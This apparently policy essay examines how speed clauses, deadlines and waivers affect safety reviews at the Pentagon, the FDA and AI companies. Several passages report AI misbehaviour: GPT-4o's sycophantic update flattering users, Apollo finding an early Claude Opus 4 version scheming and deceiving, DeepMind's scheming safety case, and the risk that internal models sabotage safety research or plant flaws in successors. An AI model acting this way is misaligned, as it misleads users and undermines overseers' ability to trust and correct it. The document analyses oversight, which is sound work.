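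GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the test office's oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. The office's authorized civilian posts dropped from 89 to 30 between May and June 2025, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. Some of its staff told GAO they worried that the services could use the middle tier to avoid certain operational and live-fire tests. GAO didn't report a case of this, but it raised the question of whether explicit rules are needed to ensure that the office oversees middle-tier programs at all.

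### Models that stay inside the company

If an AI company's own reviewers ask questions that are too narrow, the cause is usually something like competition, habit or the difficulty of measuring what matters, rather than a written speed clause.

If a company reviews a model mainly to decide whether to release it to customers, the review may come too late to cover the company's own use of the model, or may miss that use altogether. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, discuss models that do sensitive work inside AI companies, such as writing training code, producing training data and testing other models. A model with hidden aims, or one compromised by an attacker, could distort safety research or plant flaws in its successors. Anthropic has said that its staff used its Mythos model widely during the later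 stages of the model's development.

Some rules do cover internal use. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from it and to send the state quarterly summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a description of how a model has been used, including in developing and evaluating other models. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither text specifies what information companies should disclose, and that no standard reporting procedure exists. So an outsider can't easily tell whether a company has examined its internal models as carefully as the ones it sells. The federal examiners under Executive Order 14409 won't solve this problem, because their benchmark covers only cyber abilities and their access period is tied to the model's release to others.

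Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report how long their models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how the company has tried to defeat its own safeguards. Attempts to defeat safeguards can reveal unknown weaknesses. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. He could do this only because Anthropic gave him access. Companies have some good reasons for secrecy, since details of their safeguards could help attackers and details of their methods could help competitors. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the public summaries and showing the rest to regulators or trusted outsiders.

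### Good scores and uneasy testers

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it too sycophantic, meaning too inclined to tell people what they want to hear. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the company's review.

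OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

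The company then put the update through its normal checks. Automated tests measured skills such as math and coding, and aspects of the model's personality. Safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users but also covered topics such as suicide and health. Experienced staff chatted with the model to check for anything that seemed wrong, a step they called a "vibe check." Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions.

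The automated results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. But some of the expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. The company had to decide whether to withhold the update based on the testers' impressions alone, and it launched the update.

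The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company wrote that the decision to launch "was the wrong call." Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and the A/B test overrule the vibe checks.

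The burden of proof shifted at OpenAI without anyone having to announce it. As on the night before the Challenger launch, the people with doubts lacked the kind of evidence that would have counted. But the good scores were weak evidence too, because people often like flattery, and a sycophantic model would be expected to do well in a test of what users like.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of updates are seriously sycophantic, and that 90 percent of those do well in the A/B test, compared with 80 percent of sound updates. Suppose also that testers feel uneasy about 60 percent of the sycophantic updates and 10 percent of the sound ones, regardless of the A/B results. An update with good scores and uneasy testers then has about a 26 percent chance of being sycophantic. Almost all of the increase from 5 percent comes from the testers' unease, since the good scores raise the estimate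 only slightly. OpenAI should hold such an update if releasing a sycophantic one would be more than about 2.8 times as bad as withholding a sound one. That seems likely, because withholding a sound update only means keeping a working model in place for another few weeks.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch. It would rely on testers' impressions if necessary, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good." It also said it would test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish known limitations even for small updates. Under these rules, later reviews should ask directly about sycophancy, and an uneasy tester should have a better chance of stopping a release. But OpenAI didn't say how much unease would be enough.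 The promise would be easiest to believe if the company held back a model because of testers' objections, even though users liked it.

The episode is evidence of how a company behaves without a written speed clause, but only indirect evidence of commercial pressure. In its account, OpenAI mentions no deadline or rival and says it launched the update because users who tried it responded well. A business has obvious reasons to care about that response, but so does anyone trying to make a helpful product. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* argues that the update came out prematurely, which fairly describes the result but doesn't establish that anyone was in a hurry.

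### Reviewers with no launch to serve

Outside reviewers have no product to ship, so their questions are a useful comparison. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm this way, a model would have to be very good at avoiding detection and understand its own situation well, and that DeepMind's tests showed Gemini lacked the necessary abilities.

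Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined that argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. DeepMind explained the main claim to them at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft, but they otherwise had little contact with the company.

Many of the reviewers' questions came before any test result. They asked what decision the safety case was meant to support, and couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. They asked how much harm counted as "severe," whether the claim covered the model alone or also the tools connected to it, and who would use it. DeepMind had said the case applied to "internal deployment," which could mean a few researchers or much of Google. They also asked how long the conclusion would stay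 valid, since developers are trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence was supposed to make the model safe.

The reviewers then looked for ways the argument could fail. They pointed out that ordinary mistakes have caused enormous damage without any skill at concealment, as when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers in 2024. They judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the headline claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use.

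Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the developer's natural bias toward its own argument. This put the burden of proof back on DeepMind, but it also made criticism almost certain. They held the document to the standard for a deployment decision, which it may never have been meant to meet, and they didn't have to consider the downsides of a delay. They say the gaps reflect the state of the field more than any failing specific to DeepMind. If every current safety case would fail their review, failing it doesn't help anyone decide which model to hold back.

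The individual questions are more useful than the grade. A company could say who will use a model, or what would make its safety argument expire, without months of work. It could answer such questions before even a fast release, if someone asked them. The reviewers add that with closer contact they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing information.

### When the narrower question is better

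Defenders of quick reviews can reply that a good answer to a narrow question is often more useful than a bad answer to a broad one. Sometimes the broad question is nearly impossible to answer. Fewer than 150 living Americans have Barth syndrome, a genetic disease that weakens the heart, so a conventional trial to test whether a drug prolongs their lives may never be practical. Kaltenboeck and colleagues describe how the FDA rejected the drug elamipretide for full approval but suggested that the company look at patients' knee muscle strength. The company applied again on that basis in August 2025 and received accelerated approval the next month.

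Even when a survival trial is possible, it can understate a drug's benefit. Trials often let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug once their cancer gets worse. This is humane, but if the drug works, it helps both groups and the difference in survival shrinks.

How good the narrow question has to be depends on the disease. Suppose that half of 100 new cancer drugs lengthen life. A small, quick survival trial detects 30 percent of the good drugs and wrongly passes 2.5 percent of the useless ones, so the FDA approves 15 good drugs and about one useless one. A trial of tumor shrinkage detects 90 percent of the good drugs, so the FDA approves 45 of them. It also approves ten useless drugs if a fifth of the useless ones shrink tumors, or 30 if three-fifths do.

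| Test used | Good drugs approved | Useless drugs approved |
|---|---|---|
| Small survival trial | 15 | about 1 |
| Tumor shrinkage, seldom misleading | 45 | 10 |
| Tumor shrinkage, often misleading | 45 | 30 |

Montazerhodjat and Lo estimate that in pancreatic cancer, rejecting an effective drug does each patient about ten times as much harm as approving a useless one. By that estimate, shrinkage is the better test even if it is often misleading. In prostate cancer, they estimate that rejecting an effective drug does slightly less harm than approving a useless one, so shrinkage is better only if it seldom misleads. A large survival trial would be more accurate than either test, but patients would have to wait for it.

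The same reasoning applies to some middle-tier weapons programs. The F-15EX fighter entered the pathway with mature critical technologies and reached full production within five years. Testers of such a weapon can reasonably concentrate on what is new about it. The reasoning doesn't apply to a program whose critical technologies have not been identified.

The GPT-4o update also supports the defenders' point, because OpenAI was misled by asking a broad question, whether users liked the model. The answer depends on the model's accuracy, speed, politeness and flattery, and a good overall score can hide a serious fault in any of these. A short, narrower test of whether the model agreed with users who were plainly wrong might well have caught the problem before launch.

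## Do speed clauses change which risks are passed upward?

A reviewer who finds something worrying still has to decide whether to tell anyone. Few reviewers can stop a release themselves, so most findings matter only if the reviewer escalates them to someone with more authority. Escalating is risky for her because she may turn out to be wrong, her superiors may ignore her, and they may later remember that she held up the launch.

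### The reviewer's choice

Suppose she has found something that may be a serious fault. Let p be her estimate of the chance that it is, q the chance that raising it will change what happens, V the weight she gives to preventing the harm, and C the weight she gives to the personal drawbacks of speaking up. Raising the concern is worthwhile for her if pqV is greater than C, so p has to exceed C/(qV).

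In an ordinary office, V might be 100, C 2 and q 0.4. She then speaks up about anything she thinks is more than 5 percent likely to be a serious fault. A speed clause that gives her boss an easy reason to dismiss her concern might cut q to 0.1, raising the threshold to 20 percent. If she also has to answer for the delay, C might rise to 5, and the threshold becomes 50 percent. The two effects multiply, so moderate changes in both can stop her from raising most doubts.

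A preference for speed mainly lowers q, because a reviewer's superiors can cite it when they overrule her. A deadline leaves less time for her concern to reach anyone who can act, and people will blame her if it is missed. Under a no-hold rule, the people she tells can't stop the release either, so they have to persuade someone else. If a waiver cancels a test, she has no finding from it to raise.

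The higher threshold also changes which concerns her superiors hear about. Suppose reviewers find something worrying in 20 products. In ten, the chance of a serious fault is 10 percent, in six it is 30 percent, and in four it is 70 percent, for an average of 5.6 serious faults in total. With a threshold of 5 percent, the reviewers raise all 20 concerns. With a threshold of 50 percent, they raise only the four strongest, and on average half of the serious faults go unreported.

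When warnings drop, the people at the top can't tell from the number alone whether the products have become safer or reviewers are passing on fewer of their concerns. The change may look like an improvement to them, because they get a fifth as many warnings and 70 percent of those are correct, compared with 28 percent before. If they have time to investigate only four products, the filtering may even help them.

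Reviewers are more likely to withhold the concerns they are unsure about. A reviewer can demonstrate a data leak with a standard test, so her p is close to 1 and she will probably report it under any mandate. She can't demonstrate a new kind of fault that she doesn't yet understand, so her p is lower and she is less likely to report it. She may still report a doubtful concern if the danger is grave enough, since raising V from 100 to 1,000 brings the threshold back down to 5 percent, but only if she cares that much about harm that will mostly fall on other people.

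The numbers are invented. Some reviewers speak up despite the personal consequences, as Boisjoly did the night before the Challenger launch. Institutions can also lower the threshold for reporting again. A legal duty to report means reviewers can be penalized for staying silent too, and giving them a second person to report to raises the chance that somebody acts.

### Sending the obstacle upward

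In the January 2026 Department of War memo, Hegseth told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board. The board can waive rules, tests or approvals that are holding up an AI project, unless a statute requires them, or escalate the problem "for immediate resolution." Normally a tester who finds a danger reports it to someone who can stop the program, but Hegseth created no matching channel for a tester who thinks a project should slow down.

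He dealt with data the same way. An office that refuses a data request from the Pentagon's AI office must justify the refusal to Michael within seven days, and Michael either fixes the problem or takes it to the deputy secretary.

In *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, Hegseth also made the personal consequences clear, saying, "You want to block? You can work somewhere else." He added that for persistent barriers to data, the deputy secretary could reassign or fire staff, or withhold their office's money, within the limits of the law. In the department's news story about the speech, Lopez described one of the aims as "eliminating naysayers." A tester who heard this would probably put C much higher than before.

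She might also lower q, because the official at the top of the new channel has his own reasons to want speed. That official, Michael (2026), told a House subcommittee in May that he now oversees the AI office and the center that manages the Pentagon's test ranges (*On Science and Technology Posture*). He therefore decides which barriers to remove for projects whose pace reflects on him.

Part of Hegseth's speech could encourage honesty. He complained that the department had never accepted failure, "so we never fail, which means we never learn," and he wanted projects to fail early and improve. Staff who believe him may be more willing to report faults in a prototype, particularly faults they can fix within a week. A tester who thinks the whole project should wait three months has much less reason to feel reassured by the speech.

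The figures reported upward matter as well. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), who runs the AI office, told the same subcommittee that the Maven Smart System, which helps find and choose targets, and a related data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the campaign against Iran. He reported that Maven had more than 50,000 users and that the time needed for targeting had fallen "from days into seconds," but he gave no error rate.

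Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, note that the latest public figures on Maven's accuracy date from 2024, when it identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time and human analysts did so 84 percent of the time. The system may have improved a lot since then. But they say the department has no independent way to measure whether the gap has narrowed, and a reviewer can't escalate an error rate that nobody has measured.

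### What the board has decided

Very little is public about the board's decisions. Kane and Chaudhry credit it with starting the effort to clear barriers, but they don't name any requirement it waived. Stanley's statement doesn't mention the board. In *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) reported in November that experts wanted the AI office, renamed on President Trump's orders, to share as much with the public as it used to. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the board has waived duplicate paperwork or tests that would have found something dangerous.

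Its effect appears to have been limited. Kane and Chaudhry cite a mid-2026 survey in which no Pentagon decision-maker reported getting security approval for a system in under six months. The department also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its leading AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry blame shortages of engineers, computing power, usable data and testing capacity, none of which the board can waive.

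The board has a stronger case than its critics sometimes admit. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) argues that the department has historically failed at adopting technology, not at inventing it, and that the strategy targets the practical obstacles. Kane and Chaudhry, who are mostly critical, agree that removing many non-statutory barriers was long overdue. A single security approval can take 12 to 18 months, while models change every few weeks.

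Sankar, in *Last Supper Over*, praises the board for existing to say no to the bureaucracy instead of to the people building things. He is an executive at Palantir, which supplies Maven, so he has an interest in the outcome. But his point fits the model of the reviewer's choice. Before the board existed, a project leader who thought a rule was pointless also had little chance of changing it and could make enemies by trying, and bad rules accumulate if nobody reports them.

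*Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026), a comment published by George Washington University's law school, objects that Hegseth treated speed and oversight as a trade-off in the memo. Tests and approvals used to be the baseline, but the memo made them negotiable. The comment also argues that "any lawful use" contracts shift risk management from the supplier to the government while retirements, buyouts and layoffs are removing the staff who would have to do it.

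The point about staff is the hardest for the department to answer. An official needs to know what a rule prevents in order to waive it sensibly, and the people who know are often leaving. Oliverio reported that the department's responsible-AI office was already short of staff. Still, the comment is based on the text of the memo and doesn't identify a waiver that did harm. The department could settle part of the argument by sending Congress a list of every requirement the board has waived, with any objection from the office that wrote it. That would take little time and wouldn't delay any project.

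### A test office with its own channel

Congress had already tried to get concerns passed upward. The armed services used to test their own weapons and then recommend buying them, so a tester's bad news went first to the people who wanted the weapon. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, gives the example of the M16 rifle, which soldiers received without adequate testing and which failed in combat.

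In 1983 Congress created the independent test director's post and reserved it for a civilian. By law, the director can take concerns to the secretary of defense without anyone else's approval and reports to Congress every year. This reporting raises q, because more people with power hear the concern. The post also lowers C, because the service whose weapon looks bad doesn't control the director's career.

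The staff cuts of May 2025 weakened this channel. Hegseth allowed only seven days to carry them out, according to Kane and Chaudhry, and the office then shortened its oversight list. The services can still test the programs that left the list, but their testers no longer have an independent office that can report problems outside the chain of command. In *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, Terrill (2026) reports that the Pentagon defends the cuts as a way to save money. Almost any cut in testing saves money at first, but the savings can disappear if a faulty weapon later needs expensive repairs.

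On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its public website. The department called this "a proactive measure" to strengthen operational security. According to 24 Канал's *Пентагон закрив доступ до звітів про випробування зброї*, a Ukrainian news report, officials feared that adversaries could use AI to exploit the data. This fear is plausible, because a capable model could read every report and combine details that look harmless separately into a list of weaknesses.

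However, this is a weak reason to hide old reports. Any serious adversary could have copied them during the years they were public, and POGO found that the files were still on the same website on August 17, though the links to them were gone. The argument is stronger for future reports, which could describe weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet. Even so, Congress requires the annual report to include an unclassified version, and POGO argues that federal law requires the department to publish it.

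Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross protested in an August letter to Hegseth. Members of Congress can still get the reports, so the director still has a formal way to inform them. But reporters, outside engineers and soldiers' families can no longer easily find the reports, and a member of Congress is more likely to press the Pentagon about a bad test result if voters are also asking about it.

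### A network rated very high risk

In 2025 a concern about an Army prototype did reach someone with power, because the person who raised it also had power. The Army was developing Next Generation Command and Control, a battlefield network that lets commanders share data and direct troops. A team of companies led by the military technology company Anduril had built an early version for one division.

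On September 5 the Army's chief technology officer wrote a memo that rated the prototype "very high risk." According to reports by Breaking Defense and Reuters in October, the Army couldn't control what each user saw, monitor what users were doing, or verify that the software was secure. An intruder might have gained lasting access without anyone noticing. One application had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

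The Army replied that early prototyping exists to find and fix such faults, and that it had already dealt with the worst of them. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot. If the Army's account is right, rapid acquisition worked as it should, because the reviewer found a serious fault while only one division had the system and the developers repaired it without stopping the program.

This case was also easy to escalate. The faults were definite and concerned secrecy, which the Pentagon takes seriously, and the official who reported them had to approve the system before it could run on Army networks. The public knows about the memo only because someone gave it to reporters, and outsiders can't check how complete the repairs were. Four months later, Hegseth listed that kind of approval among the "blockers" to eliminate. If the same official refused a system now, its managers could ask the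 Barrier Removal Board to intervene.

### Aducanumab

Objections to the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab came from several sources and reached the decision-makers, who approved the drug anyway. In March 2019 its developer, Biogen, stopped two large trials because an early analysis predicted that they would fail. With more data, one trial turned out to be positive: patients on the high dose declined 22 percent more slowly than patients on a placebo. The other trial still showed no benefit. Biogen applied for ordinary approval in July 2020.

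The FDA's reviewers disagreed about the drug. The clinical team favored it, while the statistical reviewer found no compelling evidence that it slowed the disease. On November 6, 2020, the agency's outside advisers voted on several questions:

| Question to the advisers | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the positive trial, viewed alone, give strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
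| Given all the evidence, is it reasonable to treat that trial as the main proof? | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Is there strong evidence of an effect on the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |

On June 7, 2021, the FDA granted accelerated approval, using the removal of amyloid as a surrogate endpoint. Amyloid is a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. An FDA official had told the advisers at their meeting that the agency wasn't using amyloid this way, so they never voted on whether removing it was reasonably likely to help patients. Three of them resigned in protest.

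In December 2022 the staff of two House committees published the results of an 18-month investigation and described the approval process as "rife with irregularities." They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year from July 2019. The FDA and Biogen had also jointly written the advisers' main briefing document, which didn't adequately represent the disagreement inside the agency. The FDA had considered the drug for ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to the accelerated route after about three weeks of review.

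The objectors had shown that the evidence of slower decline was poor. This was their strongest objection, but the accelerated route made it less relevant because the agency no longer needed that evidence. Nobody had silenced them, but in the model, q fell after they had spoken. A partial waiver can therefore weaken a concern without discouraging anyone from raising it, if officials are free to invoke the waiver late in a review.

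The FDA had a real case for approving aducanumab, because the drug clearly removed amyloid, Alzheimer's is fatal, and Congress allows the agency to accept an uncertain surrogate. But it had no good reason to rely on amyloid removal as a surrogate without first asking its advisers, who could have met again within a few weeks.

### Pressure inside AI companies

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a May launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers of newer OpenAI models sometimes had only days for work that had once taken months. OpenAI attributed the change partly to automated testing, which may well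 explain some of it.

Speaking up could also be expensive. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported them. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected employees who assess catastrophic risks from retaliation when they report a serious danger. Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous way to report internally and monthly updates on the company's response. The law lowers C but can't affect q as much, because the company still decides whether to act.

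Outside testers face a similar problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer who gives outsiders confidential access can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their assessment. Readers can rarely tell from public information alone whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. The paper says auditors should be able to adjust their scope when they find something unexpected, and to send full reports to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. The board would then no longer depend entirely on management to hear about a problem.

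Safety concerns have sometimes changed a release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing it. Anthropic trained the model further and published Apollo's advice when it released the later version in May 2025. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model that anyone could download, saying it needed more safety tests, and released the model in August. OpenAI didn't say who had asked for the delay, so the delay is weaker evidence that staff can change a decision.

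Apollo had test results, but the testers who were uneasy about the GPT-4o update in 2025 had only an impression, and OpenAI launched it anyway. The model predicts this pattern, but three cases can't establish it. Companies also choose which of these stories to publish, and they have little reason to describe a warning they ignored if nothing went wrong.

### Unraised and overruled

Officials who overrule a concern usually leave a record. Investigators can then find out who made the decision and why, and others can use the objection later, as insurers could when they refused to pay for aducanumab. Overruling a reviewer can also be right, because her superiors may know about benefits or alternatives that she doesn't.

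A concern that nobody raises leaves hardly any trace. If the product later fails, the failure looks like bad luck, and the people in charge can truthfully say that no one warned them. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers did object, but their objection never reached the officials who could have stopped the launch. Somebody objected in most of the cases that become public, so we can't tell from those cases how many reviewers kept quiet.

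The remedies differ as well. If officials overrule too many good warnings, Congress or a company's board can require written reasons or give the decision to someone else. Neither step helps with warnings that testers never send. To find those, an auditor would have to compare testers' private notes with their reports, or ask them anonymously what they left out. If a tester's notes mention a fault ten times and her reports never do, her superiors aren't getting warnings they need, even if the product has worked so far.

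This kind of silence is less of a risk in drug review than in most fields, because reviewers have to write down their conclusions and the FDA publishes many of its reviews after it approves a new drug. The risk is greater in the Pentagon's AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry warn of a wartime strike on a building that a model has confidently misidentified, with no record to show whether anyone could have foreseen the error. Investigators might not be able to tell whether an official had overruled a tester, a tester had kept quiet, or nobody had run the test.

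## Can the verdict be predicted before the review begins?

A tester has little reason to raise a concern she is unsure about if she thinks her superiors have already decided to release the product. Critics of speed clauses often suspect that the decision comes first and the review is a formality. Checking this suspicion means separating three things an outsider might predict: the date of the decision, the verdict, and the conditions attached to a release.

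Knowing when the FDA will decide on a drug doesn't let anyone predict what it will decide. A predictable date is still usually useful, because patients know when they might get the drug and the company knows when to have it ready. Silverman (2026), in *Average Metrics In A Turbulent Year*, reports that the FDA's median review times in 2025 matched its goals, which gave drug companies some valuable predictability. According to RAPS's *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025*, the agency's drug center met its goals 96 percent of the time.

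A predictable verdict is more worrying, though it can have innocent causes. A reviewer who always approves may still be doing useful work if nobody can predict which restrictions she will impose.

### Measuring the surprise in a verdict

Information theory offers a simple measure of predictability. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, as with the toss of a fair coin. If a reviewer clears a share c of products, each verdict carries on average

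−c log₂ c − (1 − c) log₂ (1 − c) bits.

For a review that clears 98 percent of cases, the average information in a verdict is 0.98 × 0.029 + 0.02 × 5.644, or about 0.14 bits. For one that clears 70 percent, it is 0.70 × 0.515 + 0.30 × 1.737, or about 0.88 bits. Someone who knows only the clearance rate therefore learns, on average, about six times as much from a verdict of the second review.

By this measure, FDA verdicts are hard to predict. In fiscal 2024, the agency approved 76 percent of priority applications and 68 percent of standard ones in the first round, or 0.80 and 0.90 bits per verdict. In 2025, it approved 46 novel drugs and sent 19 refusal letters for novel drugs, which gives a clearance rate of 71 percent. RAPS reports that 85 percent of the novel drugs approved that year got through in the first round, but that is the wrong percentage to use here because it leaves out every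 drug the agency hasn't approved.

The measure does not depend on whether the verdicts are right. A reviewer who decided by tossing a coin would score a full bit, even though her verdicts would be useless. If 2 percent of products were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would score only 0.14 bits, although the few products she stopped might have killed thousands of people.

### What happens before the verdict

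A high clearance rate also proves little about a review's effect, because developers respond to the review before it starts. Suppose a company knows that 30 of its 100 products would fail. It abandons 14 of them, repairs another 14, and submits the remaining 86 products, two of which fail. The reviewer clears 98 percent of the submissions, yet the prospect of her review kept 28 bad products from reaching the public in their original state. A reviewer who approved nearly everything unread could report the same percentage.

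Companies also withdraw some products after submission. *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals* examines applications to the European Union's drug reviewers from 2021 to 2025. Of the 31 withdrawals whose timing it traces, only one came before the reviewers had sent their first list of questions. Ten came between that list and the second round of questions, and 20 came during or after the second round. None of these applications reached a verdict, so a clearance rate based on verdicts would exclude them all. Companies can withdraw for commercial reasons, as the earliest one apparently did after a takeover, but the timing suggests that the reviewers' questions strongly influenced the other withdrawals.

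A better test compares two forecasters. One has only the information available when the review began, such as the trial results, the company's record and any political support for the product. The other has also read the reviewers' findings. If the first predicts the verdicts as well as the second, the findings probably aren't affecting the decisions.

Suppose a review clears 70 of 100 products, and nothing known beforehand helps predict which. The findings are good for 80 products, of which 68 are cleared, and bad for 20, of which two are cleared. A forecaster who hasn't seen the findings can only give each product a 70 percent chance of being cleared, which leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty per verdict. A forecaster who has seen them gives 85 percent when they are good and 10 percent when they are bad, which leaves an average of 0.58 bits. The findings therefore account for 0.30 bits. If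 the reviewer had cleared 70 percent of both groups, the findings would account for none of the uncertainty.

The first forecaster may do well even if the review is sound. A drug company runs its trials before it applies, and a drug with excellent results ought to be approved. So it also matters which of the early facts make the forecast accurate. Trial results are no cause for concern, but a forecast that works because it includes the company's promise to cut prices suggests a problem with the review.

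The other useful test is to count the products that change because of the review, including repairs, narrower groups of users, new warnings and withdrawals that follow a reviewer's questions. This requires records of what the developer planned beforehand, which outsiders seldom have. Even the record for drugs, the best available, may be getting worse. The FDA began publishing its refusal letters in September 2025, but *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported in November that the agency seemed to have stopped.

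### The rush before the deadline

A deadline that fixes only the date of a verdict might still affect its quality. The best-known study of this question is *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, which Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008. They used the approval times of new drugs from 1950 to 2004 to test whether the 1992 user-fee law had changed when the FDA approved drugs. They then checked whether drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times.

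Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* reports researchers' finding that, from 1993 on, the FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the two months before its review deadline as at other times in the review, and 2.7 times as likely as in the two months after the deadline. Approvals had not clustered this way in the four decades before the law that set the deadlines.

The drugs approved just before the deadline also did worse. The researchers reported odds ratios, which divide the odds of a problem in one group by the odds in another. When a problem is rare, an odds ratio of 5 means it is about five times as likely in the first group. The ratio was 5.5 for withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 for a later "black-box" warning, the most severe kind a drug label can carry. It was 3.3 for companies discontinuing at least one dosage form, such as a particular tablet.

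The estimates were very uncertain. The 95 percent interval was 1.3 to 27.8 for withdrawals and 1.2 to 20.5 for severe warnings. If 1 percent of other drugs are eventually withdrawn, the first interval is consistent with a withdrawal rate of anywhere from 1.3 percent to about 22 percent for drugs approved near the deadline. Very few drugs are withdrawn for safety reasons, so a handful of cases or a few classification errors could change the result considerably.

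FDA officials made roughly that objection in a letter to the same journal later in 2008. Clark Nardinelli and two colleagues disputed the researchers' data and reported that the link was no longer statistically significant when they used the agency's own records. Harvard Magazine reported in 2008 that withdrawals were about three times as likely, a smaller figure than in the original article, and that severe warnings were two to seven times as likely.

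### The second study

Carpenter returned to the question in 2012 with more years of data and different colleagues, including Chattopadhyay. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* begins by estimating how the chance of approval changed from month to month for 1,034 drugs. Once the six-month deadline for priority drugs was in force, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the rate had fallen almost twelvefold. For standard drugs, the rate peaked in month 12 when the deadline was 12 months, and the peak moved to month 10 when the deadline changed to 10 months. That shift is hard to explain by anything except the deadline.

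The estimates show smaller peaks about three months after each deadline as well. These probably come from the three-month extensions for major amendments.

For the safety comparison, the researchers used 337 drugs approved after 1992. They adjusted for the disease each drug treated, its novelty, its priority status, the company's experience and the year. The table compares their odds ratios with the original ones and gives 95 percent confidence intervals. The 2012 intervals were calculated from the standard errors the researchers published.

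| Event after approval | 2008 study | 2012 study |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety | 5.5 (1.3 to 27.8) | 6.9 (1.5 to 32) |
| New black-box warning | 4.4 (1.2 to 20.5) | 3.3 (1.2 to 8.7) |
| Dosage form discontinued | 3.3 (1.5 to 7.5) | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.9) |

Drugs approved near the deadline also had about 1.7 times as many safety alerts. So the two main results held, although the intervals remained wide and the effect on dosage forms was no longer distinguishable from chance. The second study covers many of the same drugs as the first, so the two aren't independent.

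Carpenter and colleagues suspect the damage happens in the last weeks of a review, when staff settle the label and consult outside advisers. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of a rush to finalize labels at the end of reviews. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine that the FDA fears criticism for missing a deadline more than losing money. Investors and patient groups know the date and complain at once if the FDA misses it, whereas a mistake caused by hurrying may take years to appear.

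### Hard drugs or hurried reviewers?

Another possible explanation is that reviewers finish easy drugs early and need until the deadline for difficult ones. Suppose 2 percent of easy drugs and 8 percent of difficult ones later get a severe warning, whatever the reviewers do. If the FDA approved all the easy drugs early and all the difficult ones just before the deadline, the odds ratio would be about 4.3, close to the 2008 figure, even though the deadline did no harm.

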